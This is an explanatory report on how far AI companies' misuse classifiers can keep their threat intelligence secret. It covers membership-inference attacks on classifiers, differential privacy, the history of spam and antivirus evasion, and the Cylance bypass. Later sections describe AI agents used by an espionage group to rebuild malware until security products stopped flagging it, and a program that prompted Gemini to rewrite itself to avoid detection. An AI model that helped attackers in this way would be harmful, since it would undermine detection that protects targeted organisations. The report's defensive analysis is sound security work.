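Finally, the attacker had a comparable reference model, trained on similar data, to show how confident a classifier would be had it not been trained on the example. Hughes and colleagues argue that public safety classifiers such as Llama Guard could serve as reference models. They would give a less precise comparison for a classifier built on private intelligence, because differences in confidence could come from the company's other intelligence rather than the example being tested.

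Training set size also matters. Most of Hughes and colleagues' classifiers learned from 800 to 5,000 examples each, while Alfano and colleagues trained their activation probe on more than a million passages. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that larger production systems may memorise differently. They also applied the attack to a classifier that screens Reddit posts for depression, where it reached an AUC of 0.867 on both models tested. But this test used only 20 ambiguous posts per label, so a single post could shift a result by several percentage points. They say they used the same protocol elsewhere, which suggests that their other results for ambiguous examples may also rest on small samples.

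### How sure does an attacker need to be?

A false-positive rate of 5% doesn't make 95% of the attack's identifications correct. As with misuse classifiers, the answer depends on how rare the real cases are. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, use this formula for the share of identifications that are right:

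*p* × *T* / (*p* × *T* + (1 − *p*) × *F*)

*p* is the share of candidates that were in the training data, *T* is the share of those that the attack finds, and *F* is its false-positive rate. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 conversations, of which 100 were in the training data. At the rates in the abstract, the attack would correctly identify 19 of those 100 and wrongly identify 45 of the other 900, so about 30% of its identifications would be right.

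Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 13 earlier attacks and asked whether each worked reliably, with a reasonable amount of computation, against models that were accurate and not badly overfitted. None met all of these conditions. To count as reliable, an attack had to be right about 95% of the examples it identified as training data when one candidate in ten was a training example. Only 16 of the 61 combinations of attack and dataset achieved this. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) also found that LiRA, the leading method and the one Hughes and colleagues built on, was substantially less precise against models that generalise well.

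This is good evidence that the danger to ordinary people, who could plausibly deny that a conversation was theirs, is smaller than the published attacks suggest. It is less reassuring about attacks by criminals, because a gang that suspects an informant may act on a 30% chance, and plausible deniability would not protect the informant. Weak evidence about many messages can also add up to strong evidence that the company has been collecting them. Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge that uncertain inferences may provide leads for further investigation.

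### Which defences reduced exposure

Adding a little random noise to the classifier's output was an effective defence in tests by Hughes and colleagues. Small amounts lowered the attack's AUC by 2 to 5 percentage points and reduced classification accuracy by less than 1 point. A larger amount lowered the AUC from 0.87 to 0.70 for the smallest model. But as *Caliber* showed for model extraction, an attacker can average away fresh noise by repeating a query. Returning the same noisy score each time the same text comes in would stop attackers from doing this by simply repeating the text. Noise adds little protection to a filter that never shows scores.

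Because rare kinds of misuse provide few examples, developers often copy each one several times to give it more weight in training. Hughes and colleagues found that this weakens privacy. Using each example twice raised the AUC for ambiguous examples by 0.11 on average, and using it four times raised it by 0.14, to as high as 0.955. Ordinary attacks barely improved, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.59, so a company that tested only those would have missed the problem.

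Paraphrasing the examples instead of copying them lowered the AUC by 0.08 to 0.10 and still made the classifier more accurate. A classifier trained on several wordings of the same idea is less likely to memorise any one of them. This is encouraging for companies that build synthetic data from a single real attack, but paraphrasing preserves a message's meaning, including anything secret in it.

Filtering out the riskiest examples by their content looks unpromising. Hughes and colleagues compared ambiguous examples with others using three numerical representations of their text and found no significant sign that the ambiguous ones stood out, so a filter would have no basis for selecting them.

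A company can, however, attack its own classifier. It knows what was in the training data and can build better reference models than any outsider. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* found that LiRA ranks examples by exposure fairly well, even when its predictions for individual examples are unreliable. Developers could use this ranking to decide which records to paraphrase or remove.

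### Differential privacy

These measures lower the success of known attacks but guarantee nothing about new ones. Differential privacy does offer a guarantee. It requires that a training method produce almost the same range of results whether or not any one record is in the data:

Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) in *S*] + δ

*D* and *D*′ are two training sets that differ in one record. *M* is the training method, which is partly random, so the same data can lead to different classifiers. *S* is any set of possible outcomes, such as all the classifiers that would block a certain message. ε (epsilon) limits how far the probability of getting an outcome in *S* can differ between *D* and *D*′, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. In practice, developers limit each example's influence on training and add random noise.

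If ε is 1 and δ is 0, including a record can make any outcome at most *e* (about 2.7) times as likely. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that a certain conversation was in the data could not justify raising that estimate above about 23% by any attack on the classifier. The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. When ε is 8, including a record can make an outcome nearly 3,000 times as likely, and the same 10% estimate could in theory rise above 99%.

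According to Domingo-Ferrer, differential privacy reduces accuracy by two-digit percentages when its settings are strict enough to give meaningful protection. In the warfarin research, it could prevent model inversion, but *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* notes that it might also have made the recommended doses less safe. Hughes and colleagues did not test differential privacy, so its effect on their classifiers' performance is unknown.

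Researchers disagree about whether ordinary precautions against overfitting can replace differential privacy. Domingo-Ferrer compares two studies. One found that only differential privacy stopped language models from memorising random sequences planted in their training data. The other found that well-chosen precautions against overfitting gave a better balance of privacy, accuracy and efficiency. He attributes the difference partly to the planted sequences, which were unusual enough that a model was especially likely to memorise them. An attacker's oddest messages may be unusual in the same way, which is a reason to take the first study's result seriously for misuse classifiers.

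### Why it can't hide what the classifier is for

The guarantee covers one record at a time. Each further record that changes multiplies the permitted ratio by *e*^ε again, so for *k* records it becomes

*e*^(*k*ε)

when δ is 0. With ε at 1, ten records allow a ratio of about 22,000, and a thousand records allow one so large that the guarantee is meaningless. If the six-language routine appears in a thousand of the parcel group's conversations, differential privacy can conceal whether any one of them was in the data while the classifier learns the routine perfectly well. It has to permit this, because learning what many examples have in common is what training is for.

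Trying to discover such shared features is called property inference. *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) explains that differential privacy does not guarantee protection against it, because differential privacy limits how well anyone can tell apart training sets that differ in one record, while property inference targets statistics of the whole population the records came from. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) adds that encryption and secure hardware may not help either, because they also leave those statistics unchanged.

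Domingo-Ferrer argues that property inference is not a significant privacy risk, since a general fact about a dataset rarely reveals anything about a particular person. He cites an experiment to find out whether a classifier's training data included traffic from Google. His argument seems right for personal privacy, but this kind of inference is a danger for threat intelligence. An attacker would like to know whether the training data included a phone company's records, because the answer could reveal who is helping the investigators. *QuanText* (2026) describes research on the narrower question of whether a property occurs in the data at all, which would interest the parcel group even more.

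A classifier can also leak defenders' own secrets. *Lessons Learned* (2022) describes a hypothetical attacker who obtains the intrusion detector guarding a company's network. Because the detector was trained on that network's traffic, the attacker might work out which operating system most of the computers run, or whether they lack certain security patches.

Some researchers have designed privacy guarantees that protect properties of a whole dataset. The mechanisms in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) made property inference less accurate and preserved much more of the data's usefulness than applying differential privacy to large groups of records. They suit a company that wants to hide one property of its data and learn another, for example to hide which phone company supplied the records but still learn what the fraud looks like.

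Differential privacy can't reconcile detection with secrecy when the secret is what the classifier must detect. Suppose the company treated all of the parcel group's conversations as a single record and applied differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0. If a classifier trained without those conversations would catch 2% of the group's new messages, one trained with them could catch no more than about 5.4% on average, because the guarantee limits useful changes in the classifier's behaviour as strictly as revealing ones.

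## What did spam and malware defenders learn about secret rules?

A company that can't hide the pattern its classifier detects needs to know how much it loses when attackers discover that pattern. Spam and malware defenders have argued about this for decades, and some have measured it.

### Filters that differ for each user

In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) explained why he gave up writing rules to catch spam. Simple rules worked well at first. A rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his other mail. But after about six months he was still struggling to catch the last few per cent of spam, and stricter rules flagged more innocent messages.

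He switched to a filter that counted the words in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. From these counts it estimated, for each word, the probability *p* that a message containing it was spam. It then combined the 15 most telling words in each new message:

*P* = *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ / (*p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ))

For example, two words with spam probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99 give a combined probability of 99.97%. Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail.

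Graham could publish his whole spam-filtering method because the word probabilities would differ from one person to the next. He got a lot of mail about Lisp, a programming language, and no spam that mentioned it, so the word was "effectively a kind of password" for writing to him. A spammer who knew the formula still wouldn't know these passwords, and learning one person's would help very little with anyone else's. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle quite well, with each user's mail as the key.

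Graham thought any plan for filtering spam had to work even "if the spammers knew exactly what you were doing". To beat his filter, they would have to make their messages look like the recipient's ordinary mail, which leaves little room for a sales pitch. He estimated that the response rate to spam was at most 15 per million, so a filter that forced spammers to write duller pitches could put some of them out of business.

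A year later, Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that he was still catching over 99.7% of spam, although some spammers now designed messages to get past such filters. These results come from one programmer's mailbox, and his vocabulary was unusually easy to tell from a spammer's. A filter trained on someone's ordinary mail would give less protection if that mail consisted mostly of special offers.

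Later researchers relied more explicitly on private knowledge. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviews a proposal to trust a word only if an attacker probably couldn't guess whether it belonged to the user's vocabulary. The filter would treat common words as neutral.

### SpamAssassin's public rules

SpamAssassin is an open-source filter that gives a message points for each rule it matches. Anyone, including spammers, can read the rules, and SpamAssassin's developers disagreed about how much this mattered.

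Loren Wilton wrote on SpamAssassin's *Rules Project* wiki page that people could discuss a rule in public, in some detail, without noticeable harm. But once somebody posted its text to the users' mailing list, the rule would lose "about 80% of its effectiveness", usually within about 16 hours, and be virtually useless within a week. Wilton found this "moderately strange", because spammers could have downloaded the same rules at any time and apparently didn't bother.

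By contrast, Justin Mason, who started the project, had tracked a rule that kept working after it became public (*The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule*, 2005). The rule matched a quirk in how some spam was formatted, and it caught about 17.5% of the spam in a large collection and no legitimate mail. It became public in the project's source code in May 2004 and reached ordinary users in a release that September. Its catch stayed about level for the first four months and then declined slowly. A year after publication, it was "still hitting a good portion of spam".

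This evidence is inconclusive because Wilton gave an estimate without data, and Mason deliberately picked one very successful rule to show that some could last. Both could easily be right. Mason's rule matched a by-product of the software that sent the spam, and he suspected that many spammers used pirated copies they couldn't update, whereas a spammer can edit a telltale phrase in a minute. Publicity may matter too, since a post on a mailing list draws attention to a rule that would otherwise go unnoticed in a download.

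Secrecy did not protect the spam filter at AOL, then a huge internet provider. SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* describes how spammers began adding text to their messages that defeated filters based on shared fingerprints of known spam. SpamAssassin's developers assumed the target was a group of open-source tools that worked this way, until they saw the documentation for a spam-sending program. It identified the real target as a similar system that AOL had kept secret. The spammers had apparently worked out how to evade it by trial and error. The developers were defending their own policy in telling this story, but a document written for spammers is better evidence than most in this debate. The story also suggests that attackers choose targets by size. Mason thought SpamAssassin's own rules lasted partly because AOL's customers were a "juicy pool of gullible targets"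 by comparison.

He also argued that openness lets outsiders test and improve the rules and helps newcomers learn the trade. A secret that gives a few sites better filtering for a few months may not be worth keeping, because somebody else may rediscover it, and publishing it forces the makers of spam software to keep changing their product, which makes more work for them and annoys their customers. He made one firm exception, for information needed to convict a major spammer, which he would keep secret. He also declined to discuss some techniques, ending his case for openness with the words "There are other techniques, also, but let's not talk about them here".

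Mason's main remedy was to publish new rules quickly, so the filter could keep up when spammers changed their methods. For a time the project ran a system that generated rules automatically from hundreds of megabytes of spam a day, collected at addresses set up as traps. The system published a new set every four hours, according to SpamAssassin's *The "sought" ruleset*, but the project has since retired the system.

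Large email providers now publish advice for honest senders but keep their filters private, much as AOL did. Google, for example, requires bulk senders to Gmail to authenticate their messages and keep the share that recipients report as spam below 0.3%. It also shows senders their own complaint rates, but it doesn't publish how its filter weighs the contents of a message.

### What retraining recovered

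Researchers tried to work out what happens when both sides keep adapting. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated filtering as a game in which a spammer alters a message only when it pays:

*W*(*x*, *x*′) < *U*(passed) − *U*(blocked)

*W* is the cost of changing message *x* into the disguised version *x*′, and *U* is what each outcome is worth to the spammer. In the experiments, the value of getting a message through equaled the cost of 20 small changes to its text.

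The test mail came from a linguistics mailing list and included 481 spam messages. An ordinary filter missed 94 of them. When a simulated spammer disguised the messages in the best possible way, the filter missed all 481. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that worked out which messages a spammer would have disguised, and how. It missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer's choice of changes was restricted, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the improved filter still missed 164.

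The recovery depended on a secret, though. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knew everything about the original filter but didn't know that the defender expected a disguise. When they let the game continue for several rounds, both sides kept changing strategy. A disguise that worked in one round looked suspicious in the next, so the spammer dropped it. The filter then stopped treating it as suspicious, and it worked again. A company that retrains only on recent attacks could likewise become vulnerable to old ones again.

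In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek called the assumptions about the spammer's knowledge unrealistic and tested a simpler defence. They trained two common types of filter on the 500,000 Hotmail messages from their formal work on evasion, then attacked the filters with and without feedback.

Hiding the filter's decisions made the attack harder but didn't stop it. With no feedback, the simulated spammer needed 112 changes per message to get half of the blocked spam past the first filter and 149 to get it past the second. With feedback on more than 60,000 test messages, it needed 29 for the first and 9 for the second. The second filter was more accurate on ordinary mail but easier to beat once the spammer had feedback.

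Retraining reversed nearly all of the damage:

| Filter | Attack | Fall in spam blocked, before retraining | Fall in spam blocked, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler filter | Fewer test messages | 62.5% | None |
| Simpler filter | More test messages | 87.2% | None |
| More accurate filter | Fewer test messages | 99.8% | None |
| More accurate filter | More test messages | 99.9% | 0.15% |

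In this preliminary experiment, the retrained filters faced the same kind of disguise they had just learned from, and the spammer had no chance to find a new one. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can adapt.

The defender also needs labelled examples of the new attack. Hotmail had volunteers who marked their mail as spam or legitimate, but an AI company may have a handful of cases that investigators found by hand. Lowd and Meek made up for a small sample by duplicating the new examples until the filter gave them enough weight. Hughes and colleagues later found that this practice makes a classifier's ambiguous training examples easier to identify, so a company that retrains this way to protect its filter could expose its sources.

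Constant retraining also takes a lot of resources. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) describes a group of classifiers that could detect a probable drop in its performance and retrain itself, which significantly reduced the number of retrainings on spam from blogs.

### Closed and open antivirus

In 1990 the trade magazine Virus Bulletin tested Symantec's Norton Anti-Virus in front of an independent witness. The product missed 11 known viruses and variants, even though the magazine had for months been printing byte patterns that would detect them. Printing the patterns let virus writers read them, but it also let customers check the products they had bought.

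Most antivirus companies chose secrecy anyway. In *AntiViruses under the Microscope*, Botacin, Domingues and colleagues (2022) observe that "little is known about their real internals", including the size of a typical signature database and how often companies update it. They quote an earlier author's remark that the antivirus community "isn't in the habit of giving its secrets". They accept that vendors in a competitive market have a right to keep their code private, but argue that the secrecy leads academics to design detectors for conditions that real products never face. They watched popular products run and found that most detection still came from static checks, which examine a file without running it, even though the products also used cloud data and observed programs' behaviour.

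ClamAV, an antivirus toolkit maintained by the networking company Cisco, is the best-known open alternative. It is used especially for scanning email, and anyone can inspect both the program and its signatures. Splunk's *How Good is ClamAV at Detecting Commodity Malware?* reports that staff at the software company were sharply divided about ClamAV before they tested it. Some thought it "lacked the ability to detect modern forms of malware", while others thought it "provided a good baseline of protection". The sceptics' objection applied to every product that relies on signatures, whether open or closed.

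Shared formats let defenders exchange rules even when they use different products. YARA rules describe patterns in files or in a computer's memory, and Sigma rules describe suspicious events in logs. When one organisation turns a finding about a real attacker into a rule in either format, another can use it the same day, but the attacker can also read it easily if it leaks.

Attackers can sometimes evade a secret detection rule without knowing it, by testing their malware against scanners. Services such as VirusTotal let anyone submit a file and see which of dozens of scanners flag it. They are useful for checking downloads, but a malware author could also use them to check whether a new version escapes detection. VirusTotal shares submitted files with security companies, so an author who tests malware there risks exposing it before the attack begins. Criminals have run rival services that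 promised not to share files.

### Elastic's case for publishing everything

Elastic sells software that detects and blocks attacks on companies' computers. In 2021, a few days after the general release of a new version, a researcher decoded some of the detection files that the software installed and posted about them. Elastic replied that it had never meant the files to be secret and that nobody could stop a dedicated person from reading them.

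In August 2022 Elastic published the files itself. *Continued leadership in open and transparent security* announced a public collection of "the entire set of rules and signatures actively blocking threats" on Windows, macOS and Linux. Publishing rules for searching logs was already becoming normal, but Elastic said it was the first to publish them for software that protects individual computers. Elastic still writes rules from real attacks, and Elastic Security Labs' *State of Detection Engineering at Elastic* (2025) describes refining them by studying past attacks, alerts and malware samples. The published rules therefore contain some threat intelligence, in a form that a computer can run.

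When Elastic published its rules, it answered three likely objections. Critics might use the rules to embarrass the company, which it welcomed. Competitors might copy them, which it accepted as a consequence of improving security generally. The serious objection was that attackers would find the product easier to evade. Elastic replied that "Attackers are going to get the detection logic anyway", from a copy of the software or by trial and error. It said it designed rules around techniques that attackers find hard to avoid, with further layers of protection behind each rule.

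Elastic's own experience with the researcher supports the first half of this answer well, but publishing rules may still help some attackers. Decoding files takes skill and time, and some attackers will not bother, much as many spammers never downloaded SpamAssassin's rules. In a later thread on the company's forum, *Custom Elastic Defend endpoint protection rules?*, a user who praised the openness also reported that "many red team members and attackers study these rules" to tailor their methods. (A red team is a group hired to attack its own client as a test.) An Elastic representative called this "a very real challenge" and said the company planned to let each customer add private YARA rules.

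With that addition, Elastic would have public rules that everyone can check and private rules that vary between customers. An attacker who practised against the public rules could still run into private ones they hadn't seen. This applies Graham's idea to organisations instead of mailboxes, though it helps only those with staff who can write good rules. The user also pointed out that YARA rules mostly match fixed patterns, and wanted private rules about behaviour, which are harder to evade. The company said those were part of its long-term plans.

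### What the Cylance case showed

Cylance sold an antivirus product that used a neural network rather than relying mainly on signatures. In July 2019 two researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber announced that they could make the product accept most malware as harmless. They had analysed it, developed their method and written it up in about a week.

Researchers learned that Cylance's antimalware model depended too heavily on superficial details of a file, and that its makers had built in a bias towards accepting particular trusted software. Exploiting this let them get existing malware accepted without rewriting it. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the method worked on all of the ten most common malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. Cylance's internal tests found a 50% success rate,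 which would still mean very little work for an attacker.

The two sides disagreed about what this proved. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) said it was "not a universal bypass as reported" but a technique that worked on one component in certain circumstances. Within three days it had corrected the scoring on its own servers, and it promised an update for customers' computers in the next few days. It said it had added checks for tampering, adjusted the model to detect when some features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It maintained that machine learning "remains the most effective tool in combatting malware".

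The researchers said they were challenging the idea that AI could replace every other defence, and that Cylance "just happened to be the test subject". One of them, Adi Ashkenazy, said a proper fix would require choosing different features and retraining the model, which "is not comparable to sending out a new virus signature". They recommended using machine learning for unfamiliar threats, backed by older methods.

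A third party, the US-based CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, largely agreed with them. It judged that the patch should stop the specific trick and make similar ones harder to find. But its *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) warned that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering", and advised developers to keep using signatures and rules as well. This warning was a prediction based on other kinds of neural network, and the centre knew of no public evidence about whether files were as easy to manipulate as images.

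The case is evidence against relying on a trained model's complexity to hide what it has learned. It also offers some evidence that restricting access helps a little. Ashkenazy said they had tried to get CrowdStrike's product too, but found it "technically harder to get", while Cylance's was easy to download.

In both the Cylance and Elastic cases, outsiders took an interest in what the product was designed to let through. Elastic's files included exceptions for legitimate programs whose behaviour looks malicious, and the company defended them as necessary to avoid disrupting customers' work. An AI company's misuse classifier needs something similar, such as harmless training examples or exemptions for approved customers. These may deserve as much protection as the examples of misuse.

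### GTG-20006 and the cost of being detected

By 1992, several viruses were altering their own code each time they spread, which defeated scanners that searched for fixed strings. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* reported that a virus writer known as Dark Avenger had released a tool to help others write such viruses. Antivirus companies responded in part by running suspicious programs in a sealed environment to see what they did. Botacin and colleagues found that many products still do this.

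Those viruses changed by a built-in procedure, regardless of whether they were detected, whereas GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group that rebuilt its malware with AI agents, could react to being caught. Anthropic says its evidence is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments have tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

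Its agents checked whether security products flagged any of its tools. If one did, they modified and rebuilt the tool until the detection stopped, then prepared it for use in live operations. People stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. The agents only needed to know whether a product had flagged the malware, so keeping the detection rule secret would not have stopped them, although they might have needed more attempts.

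Anthropic concludes that "AI has inverted the cost back onto defenders". Defenders used to gain time by releasing a new detection, because the attackers then had to build new tools. Suppose it takes defenders *D* days to detect each new version of a tool, and attackers *R* days to replace it. The share of the time that the attackers have a working tool is

*D* / (*D* + *R*)

If *D* is 10 days and *R* is 30 days, they have one for a quarter of the time. If agents cut *R* to half a day, the share rises to 95%. To bring it back to a quarter, defenders would have to detect each new version within four hours.

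These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that every rebuild succeeds. Anthropic is also cautious, saying that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past traditional detections faster than defenders can produce them. Its account omits the number of rebuilds, the time each took and how long the new versions went undetected. Its warning is also about static detections used alone. A rebuilt password stealer still has to steal passwords, so a product that watches for password theft may catch the new version as easily as the old one. But if Botacin and colleagues' findings still hold, ordinary antivirus products rely mostly on static checks, so many organisations would be affected.

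Other companies have published evidence on parts of this. In July 2026 Microsoft described how the group stole data and delivered malware, which supports Anthropic's account of the break-ins but isn't evidence about the speed of rebuilding. In November 2025 Google described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that prompted Gemini to rewrite the program's code to avoid detection. Google thought it was still in development, so it shows that others had the same idea but not that it worked.

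Some of the group's malware was also designed to freeze security updates on the victim's computer, so that new signatures would never reach it, however quickly a company wrote them.

### What is different for an AI company

This history is a rough guide to which findings a company should put in a classifier that attackers can test. Secrecy mattered less than how much work an attacker had to do to change what the defender detected. Mason's formatting rule kept working for a year while public because spammers would have needed new software to evade it. AOL's secret system failed because spammers only had to alter their messages. By that standard, a visible filter should look for the parcel-fraud group's demands for payment, which the group can't easily give up, rather than its six-language routine.

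An AI company has some advantages over the makers of spam filters and antivirus products. It runs its misuse classifier on its own servers, so an attacker can't download a copy and study it for a week, as the Skylight researchers did with Cylance's product. It can also replace the classifier for every user at once, because nobody has to install the update and malware on a victim's computer can't block it.

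Anthropic can also see attackers while they are developing malware. An antivirus company usually sees malware after it is finished, while Anthropic could observe GTG-20006 asking for the next version. Repeatedly changing a program until security products stop flagging it is hard for such a group to give up, although professional testers sometimes have reason to do it too.

Varying the filter from user to user is harder with a chatbot. Graham's filter worked because mailbox owners wanted spam blocked and marked it honestly, but the owner of a chatbot account may be the attacker. If a classifier learned what was normal for each account, a criminal could train it to treat fraud as normal, and a new account would have no history to learn from. Varying the classifier at random would avoid both problems, but two honest people could then get different answers to the same question, and an attacker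 with several accounts could look for the one with the most lenient classifier.

Per-customer variation makes more sense when someone else is using an honest organisation's account. Anthropic describes an extortion group that stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A monitor based on the company's normal use of Claude might have detected the theft sooner, and the group would have had no easy way to learn what counted as normal.

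Defenders lose all these advantages when the attacker can go elsewhere. A spammer who wants to reach Gmail's users has to get past Gmail's filter, but if one company's classifier keeps blocking a malware author, they can try another company's model, or download an open-weight model and run it where no one monitors it.

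## When does secrecy help the defender?

Cryptographers have had an answer to this question since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher system must not depend on being secret, and an enemy who captures it should gain nothing. Only the key, a short setting that the sender and receiver share, has to stay secret, and under another of the rules they must be able to change it at will. Claude Shannon later restated the principle as "the enemy knows the system", meaning that designers should assume an enemy will learn everything about a system as soon as it is in use.

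To apply this to a misuse classifier, a company would have to separate a small, replaceable secret from everything else, and a classifier may not contain one.

### What could serve as a classifier's key

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two tests for a secret that a machine-learning defence can reasonably rely on. The secret must be "easily replaceable" if it leaks, and "nonextractable", so that people who query the system learn nothing about the secret. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for each input pass both tests. A single random adjustment added to every output fails the second, because anyone who knows what output to expect can subtract that from the actual output to find the adjustment.

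A pattern learned from real attackers fails both tests. Unlike a key, which the defender creates, the pattern comes from the attacker. If the parcel-fraud group learns that the classifier detects its six-language routine, the company can't assign the group a new one. Retraining the classifier replaces all its parameters, but a new classifier trained on the same evidence will react to the same behaviour.

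The pattern is also much easier to guess than a key. A modern 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and an outsider has no reason to prefer any of them. The parcel group already knows its own habits and only has to work out which one the company noticed. If it has 32 habits, identifying the right one takes only five bits of information.

Some parts of a detection system are more like cryptographic keys. Suppose a company announces that staff review a random 1% of conversations. A group that holds 500 conversations has a 99.3% chance that staff will read at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰), and knowing the policy doesn't help the group predict which. The random numbers are the key, and the company can publish everything else about this defence. Its drawbacks are that staff read many innocent people's conversations and may not recognise a fraud when they see one.

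### Swire's hidden pit and hidden camera

Kerckhoffs's principle works for ciphers, but armies still hide their minefields. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to explain when each attitude is right. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief adviser on privacy, proposed asking separately how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. This gives four cases:

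| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Disclosure helps defenders most when many outsiders depend on the same defence, nobody can warn them without also warning attackers, and nobody can order them to install a fix. An army has few of these problems because it knows who its soldiers are and can give them orders.

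How much disclosure helps attackers depends on what they would find out anyway. Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well stop the first intruder, but anyone who sees it collapse will walk around it and can tell others where it is. Secrecy therefore works best against attacks that resemble a first attempt. Swire considers how often attackers try, how much they learn each time, and how well they share what they learn.

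A simple calculation shows how these factors combine. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing a trick, and attackers tell each other everything. After *n* attempts, the chance that they know the trick is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This probability is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000, and over 99.99% after 10,000. Swire reported that US military computers faced more than 10,000 attacks every month. If attackers don't share what they learn, each has to start from zero.

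The number of attempts matters much less when a defence reveals nothing as it works. An intruder can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it exists, so Swire thought surveillance should usually stay secret even where other defences should be open.

Acting on what the camera records can still reveal the camera. In the First World War, British codebreakers read a telegram in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. They wanted to tell the Americans without Germany realising that they had broken its codes. According to Swire, they went to great lengths to make the leak appear to come from within the Mexican government. An AI company faces a similar problem when it bans the parcel group. If the group has also broken a more obvious rule, the company can give that as its reason for the ban.

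### A filter that receives millions of requests

A filter that blocks messages immediately is like the pit, and offline monitoring is like the camera. Millions of people can test a popular chatbot's filter, but most of them will never try anything that would reveal a particular secret. A company should expect people to discover its general defences, because thousands may look for general ways around a filter and compare notes. But probably nobody except the parcel group will ever trigger a rule about the six-language routine.

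That means there are few attempts, but the group's members talk to each other and will connect the results. The company can still control how much they learn from each attempt, which depends on what the filter reveals and how soon.

Swire also suggests moving the pits at random between attacks, so that each attack is like the first. A company can't invent new habits for the parcel group, but if investigators know six of its habits, the company could react to two at a time and change the pair every week. The group would then find it harder to tell which of its own changes had helped. Meanwhile, the filter would ignore the other four habits and miss some fraud it could have caught.

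Publishing a pattern would help few defenders, which is the other factor in Swire's table. The company runs its own classifier and can update it for everyone, so the main outsiders who could use the pattern are other AI companies and the banks or couriers that the group abuses. The company can contact them privately. The pattern therefore falls between Swire's military and information-sharing cases.

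In *Security & Obscurity*, Aitel (2004) objected to Swire's model on the grounds that people looking for flaws don't need to attack a live system. They study their own copy of a program and can reset it as often as they like. Aitel named web applications as one of the few exceptions. A classifier on a company's own servers is another, so the objection has little force here unless somebody steals the classifier or builds a good imitation. Aitel also complained that Swire neither defined when secrecy is "effective" nor supported his broad claim about it. That criticism is fair, and the model is more useful for identifying questions than for answering them.

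Another reader, Barry Fitzgerald, replied that advocates of open software want disclosure only of programs that people receive. Swire (2004), in *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, called this critique "really thoughtful". By Fitzgerald's standard, a company that never distributes its classifier could keep it private.

The hardest factor to estimate is how much attackers learn. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) warns that defenders who underestimate it make bad decisions, telling themselves "that'll take them weeks to figure out". Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard. His 2001 interviews with network security experts suggested that knowledge of attacks spread surprisingly slowly, partly because many attackers followed a script and got stuck if one step failed. This protects defenders less now that a language model can help attackers get past the failed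 step. Anthropic describes a state spy, an activist and several criminals who each sustained campaigns against multiple victims, which would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

### Anderson's argument that openness helps both sides

Advocates of openness often say it lets more people find and fix flaws, while opponents say it lets more people exploit them. Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that the two effects cancel exactly under certain assumptions.

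Testers find the easy flaws in a large program first, so progress slows down. After *t* hours of testing and fixing, the chance of hitting another flaw in the next hour is roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on how good the program was to begin with. Now suppose that hiding the program's workings makes every flaw λ times harder to find. The defenders' *t* hours accomplish only as much as *t*/λ hours would have done on an open program, so they leave more flaws behind. But attackers also need λ times as long to find each one. Their chance of success per hour is

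*K* / (*t*/λ) × 1/λ = *K*/*t*

which is the same as before. If *K* is 1, λ is 5 and the defenders test for 10,000 hours, they achieve as much as 2,000 hours of open testing. An attacker who could see inside would need about 2,000 hours to find a remaining flaw. Without that access, the attacker needs five times as long, or 10,000 hours, exactly as if the program had been open all along.

This result holds only if there are many independent flaws, which people find at random and fix immediately. In a later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, Anderson stressed that he had "not proved that open and closed systems are always equivalent". He compared his result to a theorem in economics that different kinds of auction raise the same amount of money under ideal conditions. Real auctions of mobile phone licences raised very different amounts, and economists use the theorem to look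 for the reasons.

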